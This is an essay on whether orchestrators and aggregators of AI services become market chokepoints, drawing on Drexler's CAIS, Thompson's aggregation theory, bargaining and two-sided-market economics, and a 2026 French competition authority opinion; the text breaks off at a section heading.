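# Who controls an ecosystem of AI services: orchestration and aggregation layers as chokepoints

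## AI as a market of services, and who puts the services together

An ecosystem of AI services is a market in which many makers each offer software that does one specific job, such as translating a contract, searching for flights or checking a scan for tumours. Each of these *component services* may be an AI system, an ordinary program, a data source or a shop, as long as other software can call it. Few people want to call a dozen services by hand, so an *orchestrator* takes a user's request, picks component services, calls them and returns the result. The word "orchestrator" refers to both the software and the firm that runs it.

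Many people expect AI to arrive as a market of this kind, and some hope that such a market will prevent power from concentrating. But if most requests pass through one or two orchestrators, the firms that run them may hold a *chokepoint*, a position that others cannot easily bypass and that lets the holder deny them access, rank them or charge them.

### Comprehensive AI services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, gave the fullest account of AI as services in his technical report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued against an idea then common among AI safety researchers, that superintelligence would be a single agent that rewrites itself and pursues goals in the world. He called his alternative *comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS.

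For Drexler, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. One of his main examples is translation, where the task ends once the system has turned one text into another. A translation system could draw on more chemistry and history than any human knows without needing a plan about the world, because training for quality and efficiency would focus that knowledge on the text being translated.

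General intelligence then belongs to the whole set of services, and no single service needs every skill. The set can still cover every task because some services develop new ones. When no existing service can do a task, development systems interpret the request, propose designs, then build and test a new service. Drexler treats the "C" in CAIS as equivalent to the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do any task that people can). He expected this to grow out of ordinary research. AI would speed up one human task after another, including the tasks that make up AI research, without any system having to modify itself.

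His safety claims rest on this structure, which lets developers test parts separately, limit what each part knows, and have independent systems criticise one another's proposals. He does not claim that this solves the problem. He writes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that the same development services could build the agents. His list of risks also includes malicious users, disruption of jobs and business models, and products that please the people they harm. It does not include market control by the firm that coordinates the services.

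Drexler's model includes coordination from the start, though. Some providers offer the service of "aggregating and coordinating other service providers", and a finished CAIS would include a seamless interface to all the other services. He also sketches how tasks could be matched to services. Training gives every task and every service a position in a space of many dimensions, so that a task lands near the services that do it well, and the system then calls the nearest ones. For a task vector t and a service vector s, a common measure of nearness is the cosine similarity, (t · s) / (|t| |s|), which is close to 1 for a good match and close to 0 for an unrelated pair. Drexler cites Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace, as evidence that such matching works at scale, because it used a nearest-neighbour algorithm to recommend products across billions of items and customers. He does not discuss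 the commercial side of this example, which is that the shop owns the recommendation engine and decides what counts as near.

### From many services to many hands

Some people expect a market of AI services to distribute power, since no one company would have to own all the systems. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post on the forum LessWrong that also invites applications for grants from the Foresight Institute, puts comprehensive AI services first among the paths to a world with many centres of power. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, argues more broadly, and without reference to software architecture, that a more diverse AI market would reduce the leverage of the few companies that now dominate it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, credits Drexler in the newsletter Import AI (2026) with having intuited before ChatGPT that powerful AI would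 first appear as a collection of interacting services. Clark's point is about the form of the technology and leaves open who would run it.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, carries the idea furthest. It builds on Drexler and argues that general AI may emerge as a patchwork of agents, none of them general alone, which would form "a mature, decentralised economy of agents". The paper bases this on cost. A frontier model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses settle for cheaper models that are good enough, and specialised suppliers multiply to serve them.

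Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, sends agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, agent D runs the trend analysis in code, and A writes the summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone, but A holds the whole task, assigns the parts, and could give B's part to another search agent. Tomašev and colleagues allow that such a system might do without a central orchestrator if agents can find one another in directories and buy skills directly. They also give a reason to expect a busy hub even in their "decentralised" economy. A coordinating agent can in principle deal with every participant directly, which no human manager can, so the layers of management in between become unnecessary.

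According to *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author, a coordinator holds the business logic, splits up the task, distributes the pieces, verifies the results and combines them into an action or a recommendation. In the economy the paper describes, agents that contribute more can charge more, and they build a reputation that brings further work. Verification therefore deserves more attention than it usually gets, because whoever checks the outputs will strongly influence whose reputation grows.

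### Drexler's later essays

Drexler has since returned to the subject in a series of online essays. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) is the closest to the question of control. In it, he admits that in 2019 he had no idea how strong and general large language models would become. In his revised picture, these models remain as coordinators, a role in which he says generality becomes a specialty, while smaller models supply depth in particular fields.

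The argument starts from the computation needed to train a model, which grows roughly with the number of parameters N times the amount of training text D. The best D is proportional to N, so training computation grows as N². Training one model of 500 billion parameters takes as much computation as training 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 models of 5 billion. The smaller models have 10 times as many parameters in total in the first case and 100 times as many in the second, and each takes far less computation to run.

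Drexler acknowledges that this counts only computation. Hospitals have the knowledge needed to train a good cardiology model, AI companies have the people who can train models, and bringing the two together has cost more than scaling up a general model. He expects AI assistance to remove that barrier and make specialists cheap to coordinate. One of his examples is Biomni, a biomedical research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

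Drexler says that the new architecture broadens participation, since a hospital or laboratory with little money can contribute a specialist model. He also warns that a model specialised in orchestration "could direct enormous AI resources" while having minimal capabilities of its own. This is close to the idea of a chokepoint, but he raises it as a problem for AI governance and safety and does not ask which company would own such a model or on what terms it would admit suppliers. He compares the orchestrator to the prefrontal cortex, a computer's central processor and the prime contractor in a supply chain. Only the prime contractor is a business. It holds the contract with the customer and chooses the subcontractors, so the analogy implies a similar commercial position for the orchestrator, even if Drexler does not intend it.

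Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, the essay that draws the series together, reports that orchestration "has emerged as central" to AI development. Drexler recommends that competing models propose plans, people choose among the plans, and specialised systems carry out bounded tasks. He doesn't address which people choose or on whose platform, perhaps partly because of his view of abundance. If the value of resources rises with their logarithm, an actor who owns half of today's resources, and later owns half of a total one thousand times larger, gains ln 1000, or about 6.9 units. Ending with nine-tenths of the larger total would bring a gain of ln 1800, or about 7.5. The extra share hardly seems worth a dangerous race. This argument has some force against arms races, but it doesn't help a hotel owner predict what commission a booking agent will demand.

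Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher and sympathetic reader who has followed Drexler's work for more than a decade, wrote a guide to it called *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. He lists questions on which Drexler says little, including how much economic concentration to expect and what to make of models so large that only a few players can build them.

### One trip, layer by layer

A small request typed into a phone illustrates where control could lie: "Book three nights in Lisbon for two in May, flights included, for at most €900."

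The phone's operating system opens the app for a *personal agent*, an orchestrator that acts for one person across many websites and apps. The user got the app from an app store. The agent passes the request to a language model, which may belong to a different company, and the model breaks it into steps: find flights, find hotels for the same dates, add up the cost, ask for approval, and pay. The agent then contacts a flight-search service and two booking sites through a *tool-calling protocol*, a shared format for finding and calling outside tools. It receives several hundred offers and shows the user two packages. The user taps one, a digital wallet passes on the card details, the bank approves the payment, and the airline and the hotel confirm.

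Every layer in this chain gives somebody some power over the others.

| Layer | Who runs it | Could refuse | Could rank | Could charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device and operating system | The phone maker or the maker of its system software | Deny an agent access to the microphone, the screen or other apps | Choose which assistant opens by default | Sell the default position |
| App store | Often the same company | Reject or remove the agent's app | Order the search results | Take a share of subscriptions sold in the app |
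| Personal agent | The firm behind the agent | Leave a supplier unconnected | Choose and order the offers that the user sees | Bill the user, or take commission from suppliers |
| Model | An AI developer, sometimes the agent's own maker | End the agent firm's access | Tilt choices through training | Bill by the amount of text processed |
| Protocol | The body that maintains the format, and whoever runs directories of tools | Leave a service out of a directory | Order the directory | Charge for a listing (an open format is itself free to use) |
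| Component services | Airlines, hotels, booking sites, map providers | Block the agent | Order the hotels on a booking site | Set prices, or bill for data |
| Payment | Banks, card networks, wallets | Decline the purchase, or insist that a person approve it | Put one card first | Take a fee on each transaction |

These powers are far from equal. The strength of a refusal depends on how many substitutes the other side has and how hard they are to reach. If one hotel in Lisbon blocks the agent, the user loses one option among hundreds and may never notice, whereas an operating system that blocks the agent forces the user to give it up or buy another phone. The user can also avoid the whole arrangement by opening the airline's own website. Economists and lawyers call this *bypass*, and people will use it less as agents save them more trouble.

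Ranking is harder to detect than refusal. If the agent chooses flights at €420 for the pair, €480 of the €900 budget remains, or €160 a night for the hotel. Flights at €300 leave €200 a night. Both packages follow the user's instruction, but the choice of flights determines which hotels fit the budget. An agent that earns commission from an airline could favour the more expensive flight, and the user would see only a trip under €900.

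One company can also occupy several rows of the table. Google makes a phone operating system, an app store, a family of models, an assistant, a flight search and a wallet, and it launched Agent2Agent, one of the protocols agents use to communicate. *Vertical integration*, in which one firm owns successive layers, reduces the number of possible checks below seven.

### Swappable parts and a single chooser

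People who hope for dispersed power tend to conflate two properties, though a system can have one without the other. *Technical modularity* means that someone can replace one part of a system with another. *Dispersed control* means that no single party decides which parts the system uses.

Biomni is highly modular, with more than 300 tools, packages and databases, but one research group assembled the collection. This does little harm in a research project that others can copy. A large company could also run a thousand of its own specialist models under a single orchestrator, and that system would be modular but centrally controlled. If ten thousand clinics each ran their own copy of one big open-weight model (a model whose trained parameters anyone can download), the software would be monolithic, but control over its use would be widely spread.

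Drexler wrote in his 2019 report that organisational centralisation and the architecture of tasks are "only loosely coupled". He was discussing AI research and development, where he thought fast-improving proprietary tools could open wide gaps between groups and leave one leader with strong capabilities. He considered his model compatible with both that result and continued decentralisation. The same reasoning applies to services for end users, because dividing a task into parts does not determine who divides it. Anyone who concludes from CAIS that power will be dispersed has added a premise that Drexler did not supply, such as that users will switch freely among many competing orchestrators.

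Modularity may even work against the suppliers. When thirty flight-search services answer the same call in the same format, an agent can drop any one of them overnight and its users will still get their flights. The dropped service loses every customer who came through the agent and can win them back only if it has another way to reach them.

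## The argument that control goes to whoever composes the services

According to this argument, control passes to the orchestrator because few users will go directly to a supplier it drops. Users get used to asking one agent for everything, so suppliers have to offer their services through it. When several suppliers can do the same job, each accepts the orchestrator's terms for fear that a rival will. The orchestrator also ranks the offers, so it can send users to a service of its own.

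All of this depends on four conditions:

- Users rarely bypass the orchestrator. If travellers readily open an airline's own website, the airline can afford to ignore the agent.
- Suppliers are interchangeable. If only one airline flies the route, the agent needs that airline at least as much as the airline needs the agent.
- The orchestrator can steer choices. If users name the exact hotel they want, the agent merely passes on the order.
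- No other layer can cut the orchestrator off. If a phone maker, a model developer or a payment network can shut the agent out, that firm holds the stronger position.

Each condition is a matter of degree. An orchestrator that meets only some of them can still be profitable, but it will have to bargain.

### Why suppliers follow users

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, set out the best-known version of the argument in *Aggregation Theory* (2015). He divides a consumer market into suppliers, distributors and users. Before the internet, dealing with users directly cost too much, so distributors competed by securing exclusive supply. Newspapers produced articles and controlled delivery in their region, and hotels combined vacant rooms with a brand that travellers trusted. The internet made digital goods free to distribute and, in Thompson's account, cut the cost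 of a transaction to zero. Distributors could now deal with every user directly, so the one with the best service won. More users attracted more suppliers, which improved the service and attracted still more users.

An *aggregator* is a firm whose power comes from a direct relationship with very many users, which makes suppliers come to it on its terms. Thompson's *Defining Aggregators* (2017) gives three tests: the firm deals with users directly, pays nothing extra to serve one more of them, and spends less to win each new customer than it spent on the last. A firm must pass all three to be an aggregator, however successful it is. Apple's hardware business and Amazon's own retail business fail the second, because every extra phone or parcel costs money to supply. Apple's App Store and Amazon's marketplace for outside sellers pass all three, at least partly.

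Thompson also sorts aggregators by what they pay for supply. Netflix buys its programmes. Uber has to pay to check each driver's background and vehicle, but it doesn't buy the cars. Google pays nothing, since websites are open to it by default and their owners work to rank higher. An orchestrator that calls outside tools through an open protocol would be closest to Google, because suppliers build the connection at their own expense.

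Economists study businesses of this kind as *two-sided markets*, a field that Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole founded in the early 2000s with work on platforms such as payment card networks. They define a market as two-sided when the number of transactions depends on how the platform divides its charge between the two groups, and not only on the total. Suppose a booking agent wants $6 per booking. It could charge the traveller and the hotel $3 each, or charge the hotel all $6. If a fee would drive away many travellers but few hotels, the second arrangement brings in many more bookings at the same $6 each. This is one reason to expect agents to charge users little or nothing and suppliers a lot.

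A platform's power over suppliers also depends on whether users and suppliers each use one provider (*single-homing*) or several side by side (*multi-homing*). When users single-home and suppliers multi-home, each platform is the only route to its own users and can charge suppliers for access to them, even while it competes with other platforms for those users. Another economist, Mark Armstrong, called this a competitive bottleneck. Competition among agents may therefore not protect suppliers. If three rival agents each had a third of the users, each could still be a chokepoint, because a hotel would have to pay all three to reach everyone.

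*Producer theory*, an essay on Substack, raises a good objection to this argument. Aggregation theory assumes that goods flow one way, from producers through a distributor to consumers. But connected AI tools draw on one another: "Slack aggregates what Notion knows; Notion aggregates what Slack knows". (Slack is a workplace chat service, and Notion stores notes and documents.) If an employee can ask the same question in Slack, Notion or ChatGPT and get the same answer, none of the three is a gatekeeper. This seems right for office software, where one employer pays for all the tools and owns the data in them. The objection is weaker for a traveller who has one conversation about Lisbon with one agent, even if many tools exchange data behind it.

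Having users isn't enough to guarantee control, either. The theory is based on companies that had already won, which makes it easy to overlook those that had users and didn't win. Stratechery's own collection of articles on the theory includes one such company, the American property site Zillow, which fits the description of an aggregator but hasn't transformed its industry. Stratechery attributes this to a lack of integration. An agent that only suggests flights may end up in the same position, with a large audience but little control over what happens after the user leaves.

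It's also unclear how far shoppers have formed the habit that the argument requires. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist of the payments company Stripe, reported that spending through agents on Black Friday 2026 was 95% higher than on the previous Friday, and that a third of those shoppers were using an agent to shop for the first time. Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, said that sales through AI agents in its Shop app were about 3.3 times the level of a year earlier. *Agentic Commerce and Cart Construction* (Thompson, 2026) quotes these figures alongside Eric Seufert, a sceptic about shopping by agent, who called the outcome "utterly disappointing" and guessed that the previous year's total might have been a few thousand purchases. Growth from a small base doesn't show whether people will stop going to shops directly, but it does suggest that most of the people who might form the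 habit haven't had time to.

### Where the profit goes

Thompson's account of who earns the money comes from Clayton Christensen, a Harvard professor who studied how new technologies displace established firms. Under Christensen's principle of the *conservation of attractive profits*, the profit in a chain of production goes to the company that integrates parts of that chain. When a newcomer turns the incumbent's integrated product into interchangeable modules, the profit moves to whoever integrates a different part of the chain.

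Airbnb is one of Thompson's examples. Hotels used to sell trust along with the room, because guests relied on the brand. Airbnb built a reputation system that let strangers trust one another enough to share spare rooms, so the rooms became modules and the hotel's brand counted for less. Airbnb then integrated property management with the guest relationship. Google did something similar to publishers. It made each article available through search, separate from its publication, and used what it knew about searchers to sell advertising.

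An AI travel agent could do the same to travel booking sites, which currently combine search, comparison, reviews and payment. As the orchestrator, it would call each of these services separately and combine the choice of supplier with the user's calendar, budget and past trips.

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, explain why such bundles are now splitting into separate services. They start from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that firms exist because using a market has its own costs. A company that needed AI for its accounts could have bought a document reader, a ledger tool and a checking tool from three makers. But it would have had to find the tools, trace errors from one to the next, and notice that one wrote dates as MM-DD-YYYY while another expected YYYY-MM-DD. Most customers paid for a finished product instead. An agent can now assemble the tools, so customers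 become less willing to pay for a product the agent could put together cheaply.

Profit should go to whatever remains scarce, and none of this proves that will be the orchestrator. Manidis and Roberts (2026) argue in *The Commanding Heights* that new frontier models become commodities within months and that lasting wealth goes to the positions "intelligence must pass through to reach its utility". They point out that Gutenberg went insolvent and that the great railway fortunes went to men who never built a locomotive. Their argument supports the idea of a chokepoint but doesn't establish where it will be. An orchestrator is largely a model plus a *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, memory, permissions and a loop to work in. If many firms can build one, orchestrators become interchangeable too, and the scarce position may be the phone, the warehouse or the hospital's records.

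Some suppliers are also easier to replace than others. Thompson concedes that where supply is highly differentiated, aggregators such as Netflix have to buy it and remain vulnerable to rivals with more money. Hydari and Muzaffar add that a specialist firm is harder to replace when it can answer for its results, as an auditor does by signing the accounts.

### A bargain over one sale

A small model shows how bypass and interchangeability together set the price of access. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real market.

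A shop earns a margin m on each sale it makes through an agent, before it pays the agent anything. If the two fail to agree, the shop still makes a share b of those sales, because some customers come to it by another route. The agent loses l per sale in that case, because some of its users notice the gap and leave. Suppose they do agree, on a fee f per sale. The shop then earns m − f instead of bm, so the deal is worth (1 − b)m − f to the shop. The agent earns f instead of losing l, so the deal is worth f + l to the agent. If they split the gains equally, the two amounts are the same:

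(1 − b)m − f = f + l

Solving for the fee gives

f = ((1 − b)m − l) / 2

If a little-known shop has m = $10 and b = 0.1, and the agent can omit it at no cost (l = 0), the fee is $4.50, nearly half the shop's margin. If a famous shop has the same margin but would keep 80% of its sales without the agent, and its absence would cost the agent $4 per sale, the fee is −$1, so the agent pays the shop.

The equal split assumes that the agent and the shop can deal only with each other. That assumption fails if several identical shops bid for a single place in the agent's answer, because the agent can turn to the next bidder. Each shop will pay up to (1 − b)m, or $9 for the little-known shop, which leaves it no better off than without the agent. At that fee, the little-known shop makes ten times as many sales as it would alone but earns the same amount. It may raise its prices to pass part of the fee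 on to users.

A low b can have two causes. The agent may have captured customers who once went to the shop directly, so that the fee is a charge on business the shop already had, or it may have brought customers who would never have found the shop, so that the fee pays for something of value. The formula gives $4.50 in both cases. Thompson has the second case in mind when he warns regulators to preserve the new businesses that aggregators make possible, such as small publications and merchants on Amazon.

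Money the shop has already spent doesn't enter the formula either. Suppose it pays $50,000 to rewrite its catalogue for one agent's format. That money is gone whether or not the two reach a new agreement, so the shop can't use it to argue for a lower fee. Economists call this *hold-up*, after the work of Oliver Williamson. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that an orchestrator can exploit it without reopening the contract. The revenue share may stay at 10% while the orchestrator changes the ranking, the refund rules or the way it credits sales.

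Proponents expect this to affect investment too. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore showed that contracts can't cover every future event, and that whoever controls an asset decides what happens in the cases a contract doesn't cover. A supplier whose income depends on someone else's ranking decisions therefore has less reason to improve its product. If this happens widely, users will eventually get worse component services, in addition to whatever the suppliers lose in fees.

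### Absorbing, re-ranking and learning

An orchestrator can also weaken a supplier without charging it anything. Hydari and Muzaffar describe three ways to do this, none of which requires a contract with the supplier. The orchestrator only has to own the place where users make their requests.

Whoever composes the services can absorb a supplier's function. Thomas Eisenmann, Geoffrey Parker and Marshall Van Alstyne named this tactic *platform envelopment* in 2011. A platform that shares users with another product adds that product's function to its own offering, so those users no longer have a reason to go elsewhere. For instance, the developer of an agent that regularly calls an outside tool to read invoices could build its own reader. The new reader wouldn't have to be better than the outside tool, since users already talking to the agent may never compare the two.

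The orchestrator can re-rank its suppliers without building anything. It can change which tool the agent tries first, alter the defaults, drop a whole category, or extend the protocol in a way that suits some suppliers more than others. Competition lawyers use the term *self-preferencing* when a platform uses such powers to favour its own services over rivals that depend on it.

The slowest route is to learn from the supplier's traffic. Where the terms of use allow it, the orchestrator can train its own model on the requests sent to a tool and the answers that come back. Even where they forbid it, the orchestrator sees which tools its users need, where tasks break down, and which answers people accept or correct. This helps it decide which function to absorb next, and it can then move demand to the new product by re-ranking.

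Open protocols don't remove these powers. As Hydari and Muzaffar write, "The interface is portable; the economic position may not be." Open protocols make it easier for a supplier to connect to many agents, which raises b in the bargaining example if users are spread across those agents. But they also make it easier for an agent to replace the supplier.

Hydari and Muzaffar report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all exclude business customers' inputs and outputs from training by default. This limits the learning route to consumer accounts and to small companies whose staff use AI tools with little supervision. Suppliers may struggle to verify from outside that an orchestrator isn't learning from the traffic it observes. The paper is a theoretical argument with examples, and it doesn't measure how often orchestrators use any of the three routes.

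An orchestrator can steer a purchase without handling the payment. Thompson gives the example of equipping his recording studio. His producer, Jim, spent weeks planning the room with him and then filled a shopping cart at the retailer B&H, and Thompson placed the order. To B&H it looked like an ordinary purchase, though Jim's advice had largely decided which cameras Thompson bought. Thompson thinks agents will be most valuable in Jim's role and that most definitions of shopping by agent focus too much on the payment.

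Seufert's definitions depend on how much of the purchase the agent handles. In what he calls hard agentic commerce, the agent finds a product and buys it without further input. In the soft form, it presents options, the user picks one, and the agent completes the checkout. In agentic discovery, it only presents options, and the user pays on the retailer's site. Seufert expects discovery, paid for by advertising, to be the main role for agents that don't belong to the retailer, and he sees few trade-offs in it. With discovery, a shop does keep its checkout and its customer's details, so it loses less than it would to an agent that handled the whole purchase. But the agent still chooses which products go on the shortlist. A user comparing three cameras on the list can reject the agent's favourite but can't choose a fourth that the agent left out. If advertisers pay for the service, the agent's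 owner also earns money by deciding who gets on the list.

### Paying for computation

Even an orchestrator with loyal users depends on other firms. A large enough supplier can refuse to work with it, as Amazon did in September 2026 when it blocked Muse, the personal agent that Meta had launched that month. Thompson called the dispute "Aggregator v Aggregator". Every orchestrator also needs chips to run its models.

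Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, argued against aggregation theory in January 2025. OpenAI had recently introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Working longer improves the answer but takes more computation. A search engine or social network can serve another user for almost nothing, but an AI company pays for each extra request. O'Laughlin concluded that marginal costs had returned and that "the era of Aggregation Theory is behind us". Agents have since strengthened his case because they can keep a model running for hours without human input.

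Thompson answered in *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* (2026). He argues that chips are a fixed cost, that electricity costs a fraction of what the chips do, and that no owner of AI chips leaves them idle. When a company serves one more user, it gives up the chance to use the same chips elsewhere, which economists call an opportunity cost. His example is Microsoft, which missed investors' expectations for its cloud business, Azure, because it had reserved capacity for its own products and research. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said that Azure's growth figure would have been over 40 if all the chips that came online over two quarters had gone to it.

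Thompson still expects the firms that have the users to win. He argues that the most compelling product attracts customers, and that their money lets the company buy computing power, even from a rival. He cites Anthropic's deal for a large supply of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. But he isn't entirely sure, and asks whether supply might matter most if better products require more computation.

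Thompson's reply preserves only part of his theory. In 2017 he required an aggregator to have no marginal costs, including the cost of producing the service. In 2026 he names only two preconditions, free distribution and free transactions. Whether a company calls its reason for limiting free accounts a marginal cost or an opportunity cost makes little difference to a user who reaches the limit. In 2015 Thompson also argued that markets tend towards a single winner partly because an aggregator can serve everyone on earth. A firm that has to ration its computing power can't do that, which leaves room for competitors.

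There may be few competitors, however. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *Dylan Patel*, an interview with the analyst of that name, that Anthropic and OpenAI are on track to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they earn more from each unit of it and can outbid everyone else. If that forecast is right, the price of computing power will keep out small orchestrators and leave a few rich ones. The forecast therefore counts against a single winner more than against concentrated control.

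It also affects which firms will want to serve consumers. Companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon have to divide their chips between cloud customers and their own products, and OpenAI has paying businesses that compete with its free users for capacity. Thompson notes that in April 2026 Meta had no cloud or enterprise business to serve and had a huge advertising business to pay for consumer services. The firm that gives up the least by running a free agent for everyone may therefore be one that makes its money by selling access to its users' attention.

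### Agents that belong to their users

Software agents might also weaken platforms. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that much of a platform's hold on people comes from the tedium of leaving it or of using several platforms at once. A host who wants to list a flat on a second rental site has to copy the description, keep two calendars in sync and answer messages in two places. An agent can do all of this at very little cost. A traveller's agent can search every site, compare prices and rank the results by the traveller's preferences, so the rental site still supplies the listings but no longer decides which ones the traveller sees first.

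In the bargaining example, this raises b, the share of sales that the shop can keep if an agent drops it. Suppose that half of the customers the little-known shop would lose if one agent dropped it also consult a second agent, which lists the shop for free. Then b rises from 0.1 to 0.55, and the first agent's fee falls from $4.50 to $2.25. The shop gains because its customers have begun to multi-home, even though its product hasn't improved.

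Catalini and colleagues expect some platforms to keep their position. Agents can copy a marketplace's listings more easily than its knowledge of which sellers cheat. The paper separates total activity N from verified activity ρN, where ρ is the share that the platform can confirm as genuine. A site with 1 million listings and ρ = 0.2 has 200,000 verified listings, fewer than the 270,000 on a site with 300,000 listings and ρ = 0.9. Each dispute that a platform settles also makes later cases easier to judge, so a long record of disputes is an advantage that a newcomer's agents can't generate. An established marketplace may therefore keep some power over the orchestrators that call it. An orchestrator that checks its suppliers' work could likewise build a record that rivals lack.

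Thompson (2026) instead expects agents to create a more powerful aggregator. *Apps, Agents, and Aggregation* calls agents "the ultimate Aggregators" and considers providing them the biggest prize in technology. Thompson had 151 apps on his phone in 2013 and 689 in September 2026, most of which he rarely opened. In a passage that the software developer Reece (2026) quotes, he describes apps as "just the vehicle for people to accomplish something or entertain themselves". If people can state what they want and get it, they have no reason to visit the apps, and the firms behind those apps lose the direct relationship with users on which their power rests. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, summarised Thompson as predicting that the agent will become the aggregator of aggregators. Reece worries that this would hand more centralised power to Meta.

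The two positions are closer than they look. Catalini and colleagues also write that whoever controls the final interface a person sees "controls the economic value, regardless of the underlying infrastructure". When a personal agent uses Airbnb or Amazon only as a source of listings, the agent ranks the options instead of the platform. Users gain control over the ranking only if the agent follows their preferences or they can easily replace it when it doesn't.

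Replacing a personal agent should be easy if Catalini and colleagues are right about switching costs, because one agent could move a user's files and settings to another. But they make an exception for context that a user can't export, such as a long history of interactions that a company has used to train a better model. An agent that has spent two years learning how someone travels, shops and writes may hold that kind of context. So an agent that helps people leave other platforms may itself be the hardest to leave, unless they keep its memory in a form that a competitor's agent can read.

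Battelle (2026), in *Get An Agent Who Works For You*, doubts that agents from the large platforms will follow their users' preferences. Facebook and Google collect people's attention, Amazon collects their purchases, and Apple collects their use of devices. All four turn what they collect into advertising products. Battelle urges readers not to use agents from such companies, because those agents don't work for their users. A business model is only indirect evidence about how an agent ranks hotels, and an agent that visibly cheated its users would lose some of them. But the owner's interest matters most when users can't check the agent's choice, such as between two similar flights at similar prices.

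Who gains control will depend partly on the law. An agent that logs in, scrolls and clicks on someone's behalf looks much like a bot that generates false traffic, and platforms lose advertising revenue to both. Catalini and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on whether the law treats an agent as if it were its user. If it does, people can send agents wherever they may go themselves, and switching becomes easy. That helps whoever supplies the most popular agent, and it frees users only as far as they can take their history to a different one. If the law treats the agent as automation instead, platforms can refuse it entry in the name of security, which protects today's aggregators from new ones.

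## How concentrated AI agents are, and how they choose among suppliers

The argument that orchestrators hold control depends on a few of them standing between users and suppliers. *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, is the fullest official inquiry into whether they do. The authority opened the inquiry on its own initiative in January 2026 and received contributions from about forty organisations. It also heard from Google, OpenAI, the online retailer Cdiscount and the travel-search company Skyscanner, among others. Such an opinion describes a sector and its risks but doesn't rule on whether any company broke the law.

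The authority's opinion excludes the relationship between agents and search engines. It uses "AI agent" broadly, for both assistants that only answer questions and software that acts. When the opinion appeared, no agent open to the general public in France could complete a purchase by itself, so most of the evidence is about assistants that recommend a shop and then send the user there.

### What the 84% figure counts

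OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the sector worldwide in May 2026, according to the data company Sensor Tower. *AI agents*, the Autorité de la concurrence's official English summary, calls this a share of "the market", but the authority did not define or measure a market itself. It took the figure from an article on the French technology site 01net, which cited Sensor Tower.

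EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* reports market shares of 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, a total of 84.4%. Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) describes the measure as a share of monthly users. Someone who asks one question a month therefore counts as much as someone who plans every purchase with an assistant, so the figures don't show how much spending each assistant influences.

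The shares also depend on the source of the user counts. EMARKETER gives ChatGPT 1.1 billion monthly users. If ChatGPT's 46.4% share corresponds to that number, Gemini had about 660 million, but Google announced more than 900 million that same month. Using Google's number instead of Sensor Tower's would raise Gemini's share to about 34% and lower ChatGPT's to about 42%. The three firms' combined share would rise only from 84% to 86%, so the finding that three firms dominate is more reliable than the ranking among them.

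Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. The three shares alone give 46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² ≈ 3,026. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The comparison is rough because the guidelines are meant for properly defined markets, usually measured by sales, but 3,026 is well above the threshold.

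*AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the share held by ChatGPT, the leader, fell below half for the first time in 2026. EMARKETER dates the start of the decline to September 2025 and the drop below half to March 2026. Gemini and Claude both gained share. Competition among the three can evidently be sharp even when all other services together have less than 16% of users.

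### Easy to enter, hard to grow

A company no longer has to train a model to launch an agent, because it can rent one through a programming interface or download an open-weight one. The Autorité de la concurrence counted more than 100 models on Amazon's cloud marketplace and more than 200 on Google's. Even Amazon and Apple, which could afford to train all their own models, use outside ones in their assistants.

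An agent's maker who rents a model depends on the model's owner, who controls the model's performance, updates and price, and often sells a competing agent. Some owners also forbid customers to use the model's output to develop rival models. Downloading a model gives the agent's maker more freedom, though the authority doubts that open models will always be good enough to compete. A company can also use several suppliers at once. The water and waste company Veolia, for example, reportedly uses almost every model on Amazon's marketplace.

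Growth is much harder than entry, mainly because a new agent has to reach users. Google can preinstall Gemini on Android phones, Microsoft can put Copilot inside Word and Excel, and Meta can offer its assistant to WhatsApp's 3 billion users. European regulators have since ordered Meta to let rival assistants back into WhatsApp. One respondent told the Autorité that access to the products people already use is often a bigger obstacle than the capability of the models. Rivals can connect to these products through official interfaces, but several companies said that outsiders rarely get as much access as the built-in agent.

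Running costs favour large firms too. The opinion cites estimates by the consultancy EY that one AI answer cost 4 cents in 2023 and that an average task orchestrated by an agent would cost $1.20, thirty times as much, in 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic both won users without owning a phone operating system or an office suite. The Autorité attributes OpenAI's success to its early start. Anthropic reached professional users through partners, including cloud marketplaces and workplace software such as Slack. The Autorité also notes that ChatGPT users, unlike those of a social network, gain nothing directly when others use it, which should help new competitors. A large agent still has an indirect advantage, because it attracts more developers, merchants and advertisers.

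An orchestrator that relies on another firm's product to reach users can lose demand if that firm gives it little prominence. OpenAI and Apple agreed in 2024 to build ChatGPT into Siri, and the French press later reported that OpenAI was disappointed because Apple gave ChatGPT so little exposure.

### One assistant for each task

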